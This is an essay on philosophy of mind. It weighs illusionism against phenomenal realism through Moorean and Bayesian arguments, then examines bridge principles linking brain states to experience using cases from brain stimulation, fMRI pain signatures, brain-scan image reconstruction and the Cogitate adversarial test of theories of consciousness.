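Illusionists object that the argument begs the question, since its first premise is what they deny. In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, a reply to Chalmers, White says this objection seems fair because illusionists also have an account of why the premise would seem obvious even if it were false. White sympathizes with Chalmers but expects any argument of this kind to end in a stalemate.

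Chalmers imagines how the exchange would continue. An illusionist says the theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain. The realist agrees, but replies that the evidence against illusionism is that people feel pain, not that they find this obvious. Chalmers admits that the illusionist is more interesting and that the realist can sound like someone stamping a foot, but he still thinks the realist is right.

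In *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, Loginov (2024) reports the philosopher Daniel Stoljar's defense of the realist. Moore knew that he had hands because he could see them, and he did not have to refute skepticism first. Likewise, people know by introspection that they are in pain, without deducing it from a theory of consciousness. If so, the premise has support independent of the conclusion, and the argument does not beg the question.

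Loginov accepts this but thinks the second premise is the problem. Suppose a doctor asks what a pain feels like and the patient says it is like being pricked from the inside. An illusionist can accept the whole conversation, because the patient has compared one state with another without claiming that either has a phenomenal quality. Loginov argues that we can always interpret everyday talk about pain this way. It is therefore common sense that people feel pain, but not that feeling pain involves anything illusionists deny.

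Chalmers would answer that people find it obvious that they feel pain in the phenomenal sense. He may be right about what people have in mind when they attend to a toothache. But the first premise is then a stronger claim than a patient needs to make to a doctor, so we can't assume it is as certain as ordinary statements about pain.

### Kammerer's demand for more than common sense

Even if the premise is obvious, it might not be obvious enough. Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that defenders of the Moorean argument cannot give its crucial premise the support it needs without begging the question. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

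1. Moore could rely on his hands because the skeptic offers only a bare possibility, with no positive evidence for it.
2. Common sense is a weaker defense against a well-supported theory. It seemed obvious that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, until Einstein's theory of relativity implied that there is no absolute fact about this.
3. Illusionism is more like relativity than like skepticism, because it has strong arguments behind it, including the coincidence argument.
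4. So realists need what Kammerer calls super-Moorean certainty, which would be strong enough to withstand even a good scientific case.
5. Illusionists can also debunk the claim that people have this special certainty. If realists answer that they are super-certain of having it, illusionists can debunk that claim too, and so on.
6. After enough rounds the claims become too complicated for anyone to have a common-sense intuition about them. Realists must then turn to a philosophical theory, such as a theory of acquaintance, and a theory that can do the job will already imply that illusionism is false.

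The comparison with relativity is open to question because Einstein's theory made specific predictions that observers later confirmed, while illusionism, as Loginov points out, has had no comparable success. Kammerer could reply that scientists sometimes choose between theories with the same predictions by asking which is simpler. But it is less clear that simplicity favors illusionism, because an illusionist has to explain away something that nearly everyone believes. If the case for illusionism is weaker than the case for relativity, ordinary certainty may be enough to resist it and prevent the later steps.

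### Hume's doubts about 7 + 5

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism*, compares the later steps with David Hume's argument about arithmetic. Merchants make mistakes when they add long columns of figures. Since a long sum is only a series of small ones, people should have at least a tiny doubt about each small sum, including 7 + 5 = 12. They could also be wrong about how much doubt to have, which Hume thought should lower their confidence a little more, and they could be wrong about that too. Hume concluded that if people kept reasoning this way, they would have no confidence left.

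Schwitzgebel has three answers, each of which he also applies to Kammerer:

- A person can refuse to go on. It may be reasonable to have a small doubt, and a further doubt about its size, but not a third unless something in the situation calls for it.
- The doubts can shrink. Suppose the first takes away 5 percentage points of confidence, the second 2.5, the third 1.25, and so on. Confidence falls from 100% to 95%, 92.5% and 91.25%, but however long the series continues it never falls below 90%.
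- Later doubts can undo earlier ones. On reflection, someone may decide that 95% was too low and go back up to 97.5%.

The second answer works only if the doubts shrink quickly enough. If each one removed 5% of the remaining confidence, the person's confidence would fall below 50% after fourteen rounds and end up near zero, as Hume said. The third answer is better, because being unsure about an estimate is not by itself a reason to lower it. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 300 beans and then remembers being bad at guessing has no reason to change the guess to 250.

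In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, Kammerer replied that his argument does not depend on a general possibility of error. He thinks there are positive reasons to doubt the special certainty at every level, and that these reasons always push in the same direction, as if the person had learned that people nearly always guess too high. He also denied relying on an infinite regress. His point was that at some level people no longer have common-sense intuitions.

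Schwitzgebel answered that realists may not need a special kind of certainty, since a very high and well-supported degree of confidence would be enough. He added that they don't need a separate intuition for each level either. A rock's single mass gives it the power to attract every other rock in the universe, without a different part for each. Similarly, a single disposition might make it true that someone finds a thing obvious, finds it obvious that it is obvious, and so on.

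Schwitzgebel seems to have the stronger argument here. People are often entitled to be sure of something even when they can't justify that entitlement through many further levels of questioning. But Kammerer is right that a realist who claims near-perfect confidence against every argument has to explain where that confidence comes from. Numbers make it easier to see how much confidence is needed, and in what.

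### The dispute in numbers

Suppose that either strong illusionism or phenomenal realism is true. A woman who has just stubbed her toe starts with a probability of 20% for strong illusionism and 80% for phenomenal realism. Whether and how she should revise these probabilities depends on what she takes her evidence to be.

Suppose her evidence is that she is convinced she feels pain. At first she thinks that a person without experience would have only a 10% chance of being so convinced, while a person with experience would be certain to be. Her new probability for S is then:

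(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%

Now she learns how the brain produces the conviction and accepts that it would do so with or without experience. The 10% in the calculation becomes 100%, and the probability of S returns to 20%. The explanation has removed the support her conviction gave to realism, but it has not raised S above its starting point. White makes the general point that when two theories explain the evidence equally well, the evidence does not favor either one. White thinks realists, ordinary materialists and strong illusionists can all explain why people say what they do about consciousness.

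The result is completely different if her evidence is that she feels pain:

| Evidence | Probability if R is true | Probability if S is true | What happens to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am convinced that I feel pain | 100% | 100% | It stays at 20% |
| I am in the kind of state that people call pain | 100% | 100% | It stays at 20% |
| I feel pain, in the phenomenal sense | 100% | 0% | It falls to 0% |

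The second row uses "pain" in a sense that does not assume realism. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, accuses illusionists of building dubious properties, such as being impossible to doubt, into the idea of consciousness and then denying that consciousness exists because nothing has those properties. He would probably say that the second row leaves out something obvious about pain and that the third row can include it without adding anything dubious. Kammerer disagrees, arguing that a definition of experience either leaves out anything distinctively phenomenal, in which case illusionists can accept it, or relies on how experience seems in introspection and so repeats introspection's mistakes.

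The woman might also be less than certain that she feels pain in the phenomenal sense. Call this claim E, and let c be her confidence in it after she stubs her toe. Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence gives her new probability for S:

Pr′(S) = Pr(S | E) × c + Pr(S | not E) × (1 − c)

S rules out E, so Pr(S | E) is 0. Suppose also that realism guarantees E, meaning that if anyone ever has experiences, she is feeling pain now. Then E can be false only if S is true, so Pr(S | not E) is 1, and the rule reduces to:

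Pr′(S) = 0 × c + 1 × (1 − c) = 1 − c

If c is 99%, her probability for strong illusionism ends at 1%, whether it started at 5% or 95%. Her prior makes no difference as long as it is not zero. If realism does not guarantee E, perhaps because she might be mistaking cold for pain, the final probability is slightly lower. With a prior of 20% and a 10% chance of such a mistake, it is about 0.7%.

Nearly all of this argument's apparent force against illusionism comes from c. When realism guarantees E and illusionism rules it out, being 99% confident of E is the same as being 99% confident of realism. She cannot learn from the calculation whether she is entitled to that confidence.

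### What fixes the level of confidence

Suppose the woman's only support for E is her conviction. Since she would have that conviction whether or not she had experiences, it should leave her 80% confident of E, the same as her initial confidence in realism. Then 1 − c is 20%, and her conviction has not changed her confidence in realism. To justify 99% confidence in E, she needs support for it that someone without experience would lack.

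Realists say that the pain itself provides this support. According to *The Super Justification Argument for Phenomenal Transparency*, Philip Goff thinks introspective judgments about current experience are about as well justified as simple mathematical judgments, and better than ordinary perceptual ones. That would put c very close to 1. Illusionists reply that nobody has this support, because there is no phenomenal pain to provide it. So the value of c that a person is entitled to depends partly on which theory is true.

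This does not make it unreasonable to be a realist. A drunk driver may be as sure of being sober as a sober driver is, but the sober driver need not become less confident for that reason. If people do have experiences, they may be like the sober driver. The comparison favors the realist too much in one respect, since a driver can take a breath test. As White explains, Frankish argues that people cannot use introspection to check whether their introspection is accurate, so they cannot rule out that it misrepresents their mental states.

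The woman could be certain of one of Schwarz's tags without being certain of E, because a strong illusionist can accept that people have tags and still deny that the tags stand for anything phenomenal.

Kammerer and Chalmers also disagree about whether argument should change a person's confidence that experience is real. If that confidence stays at 99% whatever the arguments for illusionism, those arguments can never succeed. Chalmers thinks this is roughly how it should be, because it is more obvious that people feel pain than that any philosophical argument is sound. Kammerer compares a person whose confidence stayed fixed in this way to someone who fixed their confidence in absolute simultaneity before reading Einstein. Frankish accepts that people have a powerful intuition that experience is real, but thinks the rational policy for now is to distrust it and see whether illusionist research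 succeeds.

A high c is defensible, because the arguments for illusionism are mostly philosophical and nobody has yet explained in detail how a brain without experience would become so sure of having it. Such an explanation would remove one reason for confidence, the thought that no system without experience could be so convinced. But a realist whose confidence comes from the pain itself would not have to change c.

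A high c supports the starting-point argument much less than it counts against illusionism. Suppose someone begins with 30% for dualism, 50% for materialism that accepts experience and 20% for strong illusionism, and then becomes completely certain of feeling pain. Strong illusionism falls to zero, dualism rises to 37.5% and materialism that accepts experience to 62.5%. The odds between dualism and this kind of materialism are still three to five, because both imply that the person feels pain.

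## Whether a predictive materialist model must deny anything

Someone who rejects strong illusionism because they are certain they feel pain may still want to use a materialist model of the brain. What the model predicts determines whether they must deny anything about their pain to use it.

An ideal model of this kind would take the present state of a person's brain and body, along with any light, sound or electric current reaching them, and predict which neurons will fire, which muscles will contract and which words the person will say. It could predict that a patient will say "I see a flash" without containing any term for seeing. To predict what the patient will experience, the model would also need a bridge principle, a statement that links a type of brain state to a type of experience, such as "People whose visual cortex is in state b see a flash."

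Probabilities make the division of labor clear. If b₁ to bₙ are the states the brain might be in and e is an experience, then:

Pr(e) = Pr(e | b₁) × Pr(b₁) + … + Pr(e | bₙ) × Pr(bₙ)

The model gives the probability of each brain state. However accurate it is, calculating the probability of an experience also requires bridge principles, which give the probability of that experience given each state.

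People need bridge principles to infer pain from a predicted brain process, even if every one of these principles turns out to state an identity. A materialist may object that if pain is a brain process, anyone who predicts the process has already predicted the pain. This is right in one sense, but the person may not know that the process is pain. Similarly, a railroad employee who predicts that train 417 will arrive at noon has also predicted your mother's arrival if she is on it, but you won't know to go to the station until someone tells you which train she took.

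### The surgeon's flash

Suppose you are awake during brain surgery, with electrodes resting on the surface of your visual cortex. The surgeon says that current at a certain site will make you see a flash. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. Current at this site will probably put your visual cortex in state b.
2. State b will probably lead you to say "I see a flash."
3. People in state b nearly always see a flash.
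4. So you will probably see a flash.

The first two steps belong to the physical model. The third is a bridge principle, and the fourth depends on it. If the current has a 90% chance of producing b, and 95% of people in b see a flash while 2% of people not in b do, the probability that you will see a flash is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 86%.

She turns on the current, and you see a flash. She can check the second step because she hears you speak, and you can check the fourth without listening to yourself.

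The surgeon learned her bridge principle by taking the word of earlier patients who said they saw flashes. Chalmers argued in 1998 that researchers have to make this kind of assumption before they begin, because no instrument detects experience directly. They first link what people report to what people experience, and only then can they link brain states to experience. You can test the resulting principle on yourself without relying on anyone's report, but that test covers only one person, and you cannot share what you find without making a report yourself.

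If you had seen nothing, you would have concluded that the current failed to produce b or that the principle does not hold for you, not that you saw a flash after all. A person's certainty about their experience can therefore be evidence for or against a theory of the brain, and the surgeon has no reason to dispute it. If she denied that people ever see flashes, she could not make her fourth prediction.

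A strong illusionist can follow the same steps, taking "see a flash" to mean being in a state that people misrepresent as having a felt quality. This illusionist does deny something about your experience, but the surgeon's model doesn't include that denial and works equally well without it.

### Faces that change under current

In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues at Stanford reported on a 45-year-old man who had electrodes in his brain so that doctors could locate the source of his seizures. Brain scans and recordings from the electrodes both identified two sites in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the right temporal lobe, that responded much more strongly to faces than to other things. The sites were about a centimeter apart.

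The researchers passed a current of a few milliamperes between the two sites while the man looked at someone in the room. He told the examiner, "You just turned into somebody else. Your face metamorphosed." He later explained that he had seen a distorted version of the same face, not another person's. He described such changes in seven trials with current, but none in four sham trials, in which the researchers only pretended to turn the current on, or in three trials at a nearby pair of electrodes. When he looked at a television or read the words on a balloon, he noticed only slight changes that he found hard to describe.

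He also tried to name famous people from photographs. He got one of five wrong with the current on and two of five wrong in sham trials, so a researcher who had recorded only the names would have missed the change he described vividly. The two tasks are not strictly comparable, since nobody had asked him to watch for distortions during the naming test.

Later studies found that stimulating these sites does not always change how faces look. In *Electrical stimulation of the left and right human fusiform gyrus* (2014), only current on the right side changed how faces looked. On the left, current at sites that responded strongly to faces produced other visual effects, such as flashes of light (phosphenes). *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes stimulation at 52 fusiform sites, 24 of them selective for faces. Patients reported distorted faces only with real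 current, and only at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers call this part of their work anecdotal because they had little time with the patients and limited equipment.

So "activity at a face-selective site goes with the experience of a face" is too crude to be a good bridge principle. Brain recordings alone would not have revealed this. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) note that regions selective for one category often contain information about other things, which may or may not affect what a person sees. Stimulation helps test whether it does, because researchers change the brain and ask what happens to the experience.

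### A brain signature of pain

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, came close to writing a bridge principle as an equation. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In their first study, 20 people lay in a scanner while a device heated their left forearm for ten seconds at a time, and they rated each stimulus on a nine-point scale. A learning algorithm then gave each small volume of the brain a weight according to how its activity helped predict the ratings. For a new scan with activity levels a₁ to aₙ, the strength of the signature is:

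s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

When the researchers applied the method to people whose data it had not been trained on, its predictions were off by about one point on average. They also found that counting responses above 1.40 as pain correctly classified 95% of painful conditions and 95% of merely warm ones.

Three further studies, with 94 new participants, tested the signature:

- With 33 people in a different scanner, it sorted painful from nonpainful heat with 93% accuracy for each, after the researchers moved the cutoff to 1.32. When they compared a painful and a nonpainful condition in the same person, the painful one always had the stronger signature.
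- Forty people who had recently gone through an unwanted breakup looked at photographs of their former partner. In 95% of direct comparisons, the signature was stronger for painful heat than for the photograph.
- Twenty-one people received the opioid painkiller remifentanil, and their responses fell substantially.

In the second study, the signature still predicted how much pain people reported after the researchers had taken temperature into account, which suggests that it measures more than how hot the skin is. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* adds that the signature followed the pain people felt more closely than the heat, in both strength and timing.

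The researchers, though, could measure only the ratings. They wrote of the "subjective sensation of pain", but to infer that sensation from a rating of seven, they had to assume that people's ratings reflect what they feel. This assumption is reasonable, and almost everyone makes it, as the surgeon did about her earlier patients.

Ratings are only one sign of pain, and other signs may be associated with different brain activity. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that existing brain signatures of pain failed to predict people's facial expressions during painful heat. The researchers had to derive a separate signature, which had little or no overlap with the others. If a grimace and a rating depend on different brain activity, scientists have to decide which better indicates how much something hurts.

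That decision matters most for people who cannot give a rating. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* applies signatures of this kind to babies. Adult and infant brains respond to painful stimuli in broadly similar ways, but infants show activity in some regions where adults do not, and studies have not found infant activity in others, such as the amygdala. A physical model could describe these differences completely and still leave a pediatrician unsure whether they make the pain stronger, weaker or different in kind.

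### Pictures from brain scans

Researchers can also use brain scans to reconstruct what someone is looking at. Many train their systems on a public collection of scans of eight people viewing thousands of photographs. *Neurons++* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Each photograph stays on the screen for three seconds, and researchers train the software on about 30,000 pairs of photographs and brain responses per person. They then test it on responses to 1,000 photographs not used in training. A typical system first estimates what the photograph shows and roughly how it is laid out, then passes these estimates to an image generator.

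According to *Bridging Brain and Semantics* (2026), recent systems can match a brain response to the right still photograph more than 90% of the time, though they do worse with video. In *Seeing Through the Brain* (2025), a language model correctly answered 60.54% of questions about the original photographs using only the reconstructions. Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports in a Hebrew article, *Weizmann Researchers Reconstruct Images from Brain Activity*, that a system called Brain-IT, already trained on data from other people's brains, needed one hour of scans from a new person to do about as well as earlier methods did with 40 hours.

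All these scores compare the reconstruction with the photograph on the screen, not with the person's experience of it. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, review attempts to reconstruct what people imagine. Researchers cannot see an imagined picture, so they score the reconstruction against a substitute, usually a picture that the person saw earlier and tried to recall. Across five systems, accuracy was between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an image generator can produce a convincing picture that reflects little of the person's brain activity. Other researchers have obtained convincing pictures from scrambled brain data by generating many and keeping the best.

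Only the person who imagined the picture can compare it directly with the reconstruction, and faster systems make such comparisons more practical. In *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026), the person in the scanner was one of the researchers. Someone in that position could look at a reconstruction soon after seeing the original and judge whether it captured how the original had looked to him. His colleagues would have to rely on his word, as the surgeon relies on yours.

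### Two theories on trial

Lists of brain states and experiences are of limited use without a general theory of which brain activity goes with experience. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually careful attempt to test two such theories, organized by the Cogitate consortium. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what results would count against each theory, and neutral teams collected and analyzed the data.

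Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and its supporters expect that network to be mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory develops Baars's idea of a global workspace and holds that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to sharing information.

The experiment included 256 people. Some were in fMRI scanners, some in machines that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were patients with electrodes in their brains. They saw faces, objects, letters and letterlike shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few specified targets.

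| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what the person sees? | Mostly at the back | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but evidence about which way a face was turned was clear only at the back |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Prefrontal activity surges when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, at 25 of 657 electrodes; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both surges as predicted |
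| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is seen | Prefrontal and category-selective areas, briefly | The link at the back was too brief; the prefrontal link appeared only on a second measure, not the one chosen in advance |

Each theory passed some tests and failed others that its supporters had called important. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that the consortium declined to name a winner and that workspace supporters have since published their own interpretation of the data. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that either side could respond by changing its claims about brain regions while keeping the mathematical or computational core of its theory.

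The researchers also assumed, without testing it, a bridge principle that people go on seeing a picture for as long as it is on the screen. All the pictures were easy to see, and the main timing analyses used pictures that participants did not have to respond to. Hardly anyone would question the principle, but the researchers needed it to treat the missing second surge as a problem for a theory of consciousness rather than just a fact about the frontal lobes. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the same two theories in mice and nonhuman primates, which will require further assumptions because these animals cannot describe what they see.

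### Reports or experiences as the data

Scientists who accept a patient's report of a flash might be treating either the report or the flash as their data. In his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett recommended using the report, and called the method heterophenomenology, meaning the study of someone else's experience from outside. The researcher records what the subject says and does, interprets the sounds as statements, and compiles everything the subject believes about their own experience. The researcher then tries to explain why the subject holds these beliefs, and leaves open whether they are true.

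Dennett compared this to an anthropologist studying people who believe in a forest god called Feenoman. The anthropologist can write down everything they say about Feenoman, including their disagreements, without joining the religion or telling them they are wrong. The anthropologist might later discover a real man in the forest who did most of what the believers describe, or find that nobody did.

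Chalmers thinks this leaves out part of what a science of consciousness should explain. He distinguishes third-person data, such as behavior and brain activity, which anyone can observe, from first-person data about what experiences are like for the person who has them. On his view, the sentence "I see a flash" is evidence that someone experienced a flash, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, and explaining why the person said it is not the same as explaining the experience.

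In most laboratories the two methods lead to the same work. Wager's team would have collected the same ratings and calculated the same weights with either one. The methods differ more for babies. A follower of Chalmers can say that there is a fact about how much a baby hurts, which nobody has yet measured. A follower of Dennett can study the baby's cries, movements and brain activity, but the baby states no beliefs to explain, and the follower may doubt that there is any further fact to find.

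The methods also differ in your own case. If you are the patient and report a flash, a heterophenomenologist in the operating room writes down that you reported one. You may feel that this omits the most important thing that happened. Dennett would answer that the notes can include your conviction that they omit something. As a rule for researchers, this is hard to fault, since they can't put your flash in their notes. But Dennett's method is officially neutral about whether your beliefs are true, so following it doesn't require anyone to deny the flash. Someone who says there was only the conviction is adding a philosophical claim to the method.

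Rafael Harth, writing about why online arguments over consciousness so often go nowhere, suggests that people fall into two camps. In his example, a friend named John says he has a headache. John might be making an excuse to be left alone, so both camps agree that the fact to explain is that he *says* he has a headache. They disagree when the headache is your own. People in the first camp treat their own claim as they treat John's, as something a brain produced and could have got wrong. People in the second camp think the fact to explain is the headache itself.

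This helps explain why some readers think the question is settled once scientists have explained people's reports. If you are in the first camp, a surgeon who can trace your words back through your nerves to the current has explained nearly everything. Harth allows that a little more is left to explain, because a short sentence cannot convey all the information in the state it describes. If you are in the second camp, the surgeon has not started to explain what puzzles you. Each side may therefore suspect the other of being obtuse.

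Harth's camps do not correspond to materialists and their opponents. Balog is a materialist, but she agrees with Chalmers that the theory must include pain itself, not just talk about it. Harth based his division on arguments he had read rather than on a survey, so it is more useful for explaining certain conversations than for estimating how many people think each way.

### Why success does not choose between the theories

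Even people who agree that the flash needs explaining can disagree about what it is without disagreeing about when it will occur. Return to the surgeon's third step, and suppose that it holds without exception:

- An identity theorist says that seeing the flash is being in state b.
- A Russellian monist says that physics describes the structure of b, and that seeing the flash is what b is like in itself.
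- A dualist may say that seeing the flash is something nonphysical, which a fixed law of nature brings about whenever b occurs.

All three imply that whenever you are in b, you see a flash. They can also share every other bridge principle. If the dualist adds that experience has no effect on the brain, they can share the whole physical model too, and then they will make the same predictions about your neurons, your words and your next experience.

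Since all three give the same chance of a flash, seeing any number of flashes does not change the odds between them. For example, Chalmers, who takes nonmaterialist theories seriously, co-wrote the Cogitate paper with leading supporters of both theories it tested. They can all accept its results about which brain activity goes with seeing a face without agreeing on whether the seeing *is* that activity.

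Chandaria and colleagues make the same separation, between the hard problem and what they call the mapping problem. The mapping problem is to find out which kinds of organization go with which experiences. Physicalists, panpsychists, idealists and many dualists can work on it together. Illusionists can join them, although they would describe the task as finding out what produces the impression of experience.

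Chandaria and colleagues exclude a few views, including dualism without laws connecting mind and body and epiphenomenalism, because they think no mapping could be discovered if those views were true. They exclude epiphenomenalism because experiences that have no effects leave no evidence. This exclusion needs qualifying, since an epiphenomenalist can accept a complete set of fixed laws and make the same predictions as everyone else. The familiar objection that such experiences could not have caused anyone's reports is about how epiphenomenalists could know these laws, and the surgeon's prediction would still come true.

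### What simplicity and causal closure add

Two other considerations are supposed to favor materialism, although prediction does not. The first is causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a complete physical cause. The hot-stove argument for identifying pain with a brain process depends on this principle.

Closure, unlike identity, has empirical consequences. If experience acts on the brain as something extra, some neurons will fire without sufficient physical cause, and the surgeon's physical model will sometimes be wrong about what you say. A dualist who believes in such effects therefore predicts something different from a materialist. Nobody has come close to testing this prediction in a living human brain in enough detail. Parvizi and colleagues estimated that each of their electrodes covered about 500,000 neurons, so a few unexplained firings would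 have gone unnoticed. The evidence for closure is good but indirect, because it comes from the general success of physics and physiology in explaining a great many bodily processes without special mental forces.

Even if closure is true, several theories of experience are compatible with it. Epiphenomenalists accept it, and so do most Russellian monists. Closure counts only against theories on which experience acts on neurons from outside the physical world.

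Simplicity is a better basis for choosing among the remaining theories. An identity theorist and an epiphenomenalist need the same list of bridge principles, and if each wrote a computer program to predict your experiences, the two programs could be identical. But the epiphenomenalist counts these principles as extra laws of nature connecting physical events with experiences, which are a different kind of thing, whereas the identity theorist takes them to state which physical events are which experiences, so they add no laws and no new kind of thing. This makes identity theory more plausible before any evidence comes in, and the evidence doesn't change that advantage.

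It is harder to say how much the advantage matters. A dualist can answer that a theory should be no simpler than the facts allow, and that the Mary and zombie arguments show that the extra laws are needed. Someone who finds those arguments weak will probably think that simplicity decides the matter, while someone persuaded by them will think that the identity theory has fewer laws because it leaves something out.

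### What each position asks of the patient

The table shows what each position implies for the patient in the operating room. The first row covers someone who uses the surgeon's model but takes no view on what experience is.

| Position | What it predicts | What it denies about your experience | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and bridge principles alone | Your brain activity, your words and the flash | Nothing | Why the bridge principles hold |
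| Materialism that accepts experience | The same | That having the experience shows you its whole nature | Why this brain state is this experience, unless identities need no explanation |
| Russellian monism | The same | Nothing about how it feels, though panpsychist versions imply that it has parts you do not notice | How many small experiences could make up yours |
| Dualism with fixed laws, in which experience has no effects | The same | That the flash helped cause you to say you saw it | Why the laws hold, and why your report is correct |
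| Dualism in which experience acts on the brain | The flash, and some neural activity without a complete physical cause | Nothing | Why the laws hold, and why nobody has detected the effect |
| Strong illusionism | Your brain activity, your words and your conviction that you had an experience | That the flash had any felt quality | In detail, how the brain produces the conviction |

The first row shows that someone can rely on a materialist model every day without denying anything about their experience. A dualist neurosurgeon can use the same electrodes and cortical maps as a materialist colleague. But using the model this way does not commit the user to materialism, the view that the physical facts fix all the others.

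To become a materialist of the kind described in the second row, the patient has to give up the belief that seeing the flash revealed everything about the nature of the experience. Some people hold that belief firmly, and for them this is a real sacrifice. But most patients who say "I saw a flash" mean only that they saw one, and perhaps that it was white and on the left. A materialist surgeon can record all of that as true.
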